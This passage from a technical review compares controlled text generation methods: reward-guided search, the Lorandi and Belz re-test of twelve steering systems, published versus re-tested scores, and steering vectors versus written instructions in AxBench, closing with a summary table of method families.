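A scorer's own ratings can't reveal its mistakes, so HedgeTune and comparisons between steering methods both need separate true ratings. If the same classifier steers and grades the texts, every text it wrongly rates as having the desired attribute counts as a success.

Suppose 20% of a model's texts are positive, and a sentiment classifier correctly labels 90% of the positive texts and 90% of the rest. It marks 26% of all texts as positive, 18% correctly and 8% by mistake. Rejection sampling with this classifier returns only texts marked as positive, so it scores 100% when the same classifier grades it, although only 69% of those texts are positive. A second classifier with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would mark 65% of them as positive. If the two classifiers had learned from the same data, they would probably share some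 mistakes, and that percentage would be higher.

*Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifiers for steering and grading. Its method, TREASURE, works on models that fill in blanks. It fills one blank in several ways, completes the rest with the model's most probable tokens, scores the results and keeps the best partial texts. With a sentiment classifier as the scorer, 100% of the texts were classified as positive, compared with 65.6% for best-of-16 and 12.4% without steering. Best-of-16 also selected texts with this classifier, so the result shows that tree search is a more efficient way to get high scores from it, but not how many of the texts a reader would call positive.

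When TREASURE steered towards low perplexity, average perplexity fell from 80.6 to 5.1, but the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 92.6% to 52.7%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the loss of diversity. Yu and colleagues describe this loss as marginal. Their diversity figures need checking, because five of the 20 results for TREASURE match another method's result to the last digit.

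The reported compute figures also exclude the reward model, on the grounds that all the methods share it. But best-of-16 scores 16 finished texts, while TREASURE at its largest setting scores 320 candidates for nearly every one of 128 tokens, or about 41,000 in all. TREASURE runs the language model far less often than best-of-16 does, so which method uses less compute overall depends on the size of the reward model.

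The base model, prompts, output length and number of samples per prompt should also match. A larger model writes more fluently before any steering, and longer texts repeat more word pairs. Drawing more samples per prompt raises the chance that at least one is toxic. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) drew 25 continuations of each prompt, and unsteered GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. If every continuation carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.9% per continuation would produce that figure.

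### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz (2025) re-ran 12 systems with the same prompts and judges in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and found 44 on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten came with usable code and models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others, then added two common baselines and two chat models.

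Each system continued up to 7,231 openings from four datasets, three times with different random seeds. For sentiment and topic, Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers to check whether each text had the requested property, and averaged the results. A system that ignored the request would score 50% on sentiment. The table shows the chat models' results when the prompt contained no examples.

| System | How it steers | Sentiment | Topic | Distinct word pairs | Seconds per text | Maximum tokens |
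|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Learned prefix | 92.6% | 84.3% | 38.8% | 0.35 | 50 |
| DisCup | Learned prefix | 91.5% | – | 52.8% | 0.50 | 20 |
| GeDi | Small models reweight each token | 91.2% | 84.0% | 62.8% | 2.84 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Written instruction | 90.7% | 55.6% | 32.3% | 1.91 | 100 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Written instruction | 79.8% | 45.9% | 33.2% | 1.37 | 100 |
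| PPLM | Classifier gradients | 73.8% | 72.1% | 32.7% | 37.42 | 50 |
| BOLT | Token biases optimised for each text | 63.6% | – | 43.0% | 22.80 | 50 |
| CAT-PAW | Regulated decoding | 61.1% | 62.0% | 33.8% | 14.69 | 50 |
| DExperts | Good-text and bad-text models | 50.4% | – | 56.1% | 0.19 | 20 |
| CTRL | Control codes from pretraining | – | 40.6% | 4.2% | 1.93 | 256 |

The last three columns are for the sentiment task, except for CTRL, which was tested only on the topic task. The other two systems, C-BART and Multi CTG, were evaluated on different tests.

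Prior CTG and DisCup put learned vectors before the text, as MOSAIC does, so they closely resemble control tokens. They did well, but CTRL, the only system that learned ordinary control codes during pretraining, had the lowest topic score, perhaps partly because its codes didn't fit the test. It had no code for world news, and Lorandi and Belz used its Fitness code for sport. PPLM and CAT-PAW had an easier task because their only matching topic was science and technology, on which every system did best.

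The tests also differed in base model and text length. The specialised systems mostly used versions of GPT-2, and the length limits ranged from 20 to 256 tokens. These differences make the variety and time columns hard to compare. But length can't explain why PPLM took about 100 times as long as Prior CTG, since both wrote up to 50 tokens with GPT-2 medium.

For fluency, Lorandi and Belz prefer a measure called SLOR to perplexity. SLOR compares the average log-probability of a text's tokens in context with their log-probability out of context, so it doesn't penalize a text for using rare words. On the sentiment task, Falcon's perplexity was 1,911 and PPLM's was 30, but their SLOR scores were close, at 12.7 and 12.9. SLOR still rewards repetition. CTRL had the highest SLOR score on the topic task, 15.0, though its texts had hardly any variety.

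The top ranking depended on which automated judge scored the text. GeDi scored 97.6% and Prior CTG 92.8% with one sentiment classifier, but 81.0% and 92.3% with another, which came from Prior CTG's developers. On a standard set of reviews, this second classifier missed 27% of the positive ones, and GeDi did worse on requests for positive text. Averaging the three judges' scores puts Prior CTG first and GeDi third, while a majority vote puts GeDi first and Prior CTG third. No human judges rated the text.

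The methods did worse when asked for a sentiment and a topic together. Prior CTG met both requirements in 53.9% of texts, PPLM in 51.9% and Llama 2 in 48.4%. Earlier papers usually averaged the sentiment and topic success rates, which would have given Prior CTG 75.2%. Multi CTG, which was built for such requests, scored 12.5%, the same as random guessing with two sentiments and four topics. That suggests a fault in the run, but the cause is unclear.

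Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Their results support this for topics and required keywords. Llama 2 included all four requested keywords in 27.6% of texts, while C-BART, which builds the text around the keywords, always included them. On sentiment, though, Llama 2 was within two points of the best system. Both chat models date from 2023 and received a short generic instruction, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could do with a carefully written one.

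### Published scores and the re-test

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with published scores on the same prompts.

| Test | System | Published | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, PPLM prompts | Prior CTG | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Sentiment, PPLM prompts | BOLT | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| Sentiment, PPLM prompts | PPLM | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Sentiment, PPLM prompts | CAT-PAW | 52.1% | 65.2% |
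| Sentiment, neutral web prompts | DExperts | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| Sentiment, neutral web prompts | DisCup | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Topic, PPLM prompts | Prior CTG | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| Topic, PPLM prompts | CAT-PAW | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five scores fell and three rose. On the PPLM prompts, BOLT dropped from second place to last for sentiment, though it scored almost the same as CAT-PAW. There are only 35 of these prompts, so differences of a few points could be noise. CAT-PAW's large gain on topic may be because it was tested only on science and technology.

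The largest change is for DExperts, and it probably comes from a mistake in the re-test. DExperts raises its ratio of good-text to bad-text probabilities to a power, α, that sets the steering strength. Lorandi and Belz list α as 0, which turns the ratio into 1 for every token and leaves the base model unsteered. Their score of 50.5% is what an unsteered model should get when half the requests are for positive text and half for negative.

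Liu and colleagues used an α of 3.2 to steer towards positive text and −3.2 to steer towards negative text. On neutral prompts, 94.5% of continuations were positive with the first setting and 3.8% with the second, an average success rate of 95.3%. GeDi averaged 88.6% in the same test, close to its 91.2% in the re-test. CTRL averaged 62.1%, so steering during decoding clearly beat CTRL's pretrained codes in this test, although CTRL also had a different base model.

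Lorandi and Belz report a correlation of only 0.31 between published and re-tested scores, and warn that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. Excluding DExperts raises the correlation to about 0.74. Seven pairs of scores are too few for a precise estimate, but the published scores look considerably more informative than the study suggests. Prior CTG and DisCup still scored well when re-tested, while BOLT is the clearest case of a published result that re-testing did not support.

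### Written instructions and steering vectors

The simplest way to steer a model without any reward at generation time is to put an instruction in the prompt. The model samples from its usual distribution given the instruction, and its earlier training determines how much the instruction changes the probabilities.

A steering vector changes the model's internal activations instead. At a chosen layer, the network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, *h*, and the software adds a fixed vector *w* to it:

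$$h' = h + \alpha w, \qquad w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent}).$$

This choice of *w* is called difference-in-means, and α sets the strength. Adding the vector just before the output layer would multiply each token's probability by a factor that is the same at every position, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. That would amount to reward-weighted decoding with a scorer that ignores the context. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers transform the change differently for each text, so the resulting distribution has no simple formula.

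*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 chat models. The models had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

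Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for the steering vectors on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half. Another language model wrote the steering prompts. The fine-tuned models learned from 72 responses that contained the concept, which is a form of filtering. The table averages the two runs reported for each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
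| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained on examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder vector | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without concept labels, to express activations as combinations of a few vectors from a large collection. Another model then writes a description of what each vector seems to represent. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to these descriptions, which often capture particular words rather than broader ideas.

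Written instructions and LoReFT tied on the smaller model, but instructions scored much higher on the larger one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the larger model and got almost the same score, 1.08. The steering prompts averaged 93 tokens, a small addition to the input. For every method with an adjustable strength, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the user's request. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength eventually made the concept less evident too, much as over-optimisation eventually lowers quality.

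*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the verdict on sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. It chooses the best of 20 strengths for each vector and reports the average score for prompting, which has no strength to choose. This favours the vectors unless the final scores come from instructions that weren't used to choose the strength. If all 20 strengths were equally good and each average had an independent random error of about 0.1, the best average would be about 0.19 too high.

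AxBench tests whether a model can be made to mention something, which is easier to describe in words than a standard of quality. In two earlier experiments, learned labels worked better than prompting. MOSAIC's control tokens made the model refuse restricted requests far more reliably than a written list of topics did. In NVIDIA's pretraining experiments, the model trained on critiques beat a standard model given the same choice of prefixes, but the standard model had no instruction training, so the comparison was a weak test of prompting.

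### The method families side by side

The table summarizes the mechanisms and failures from the earlier sections. The last column lists direct comparisons with a written instruction on the same task, or "none found".

| Method family | What must be trained | What can change at generation time | Cost per response | Target distribution | Main known failure | Against a written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
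| Labels and learned prefixes | The model, or vectors placed before the text | The label | One response | Bayes posterior for the label | Weak response to rare or unseen labels | Better on refusals; mixed evidence elsewhere |
| Guidance on a label | A model that works with and without the label | The label and its weight | About two responses | Base times label probability to a power, only approximately when applied by token | Large weights magnify errors | None found |
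| Fine-tuning on good examples | The model | Nothing | One response | Same posterior as the label | Overfitting and lost variety | Level on a 2B model, worse on a 9B model |
| KL-regularised RL | The model, and usually a reward model | Nothing | One response | Exponential tilt | Lost variety; exploits reward errors | None found |
| Token-by-token decoding | A scorer for unfinished text | The scorer and strength | One response plus scoring at each token | Reweighted base, if prefix values are exact | Inaccurate prefix scores | GeDi level on sentiment, better on topic |
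| Best-of-n | A scorer for finished text | The scorer and *n* | *n* responses and *n* scores | Highest-scoring of *n* base draws | Selects the scorer's mistakes | None found |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | A scorer; prefix scores are optional | The scorer, strength and number of particles | Roughly one response per particle, plus scoring | Reweighted base, with unlimited particles | Final responses share the same openings | None found |
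| Written instruction | Nothing, given a model that follows instructions | The wording | One response plus reading the instruction | Set by earlier training, with no explicit reward | Misses strict requirements | – |
| Steering vector | Usually one vector per concept | The strength and layer | One response plus a small addition | No simple formula | Less relevant answers at high strength | Worse in AxBench; disputed for sparse autoencoders |
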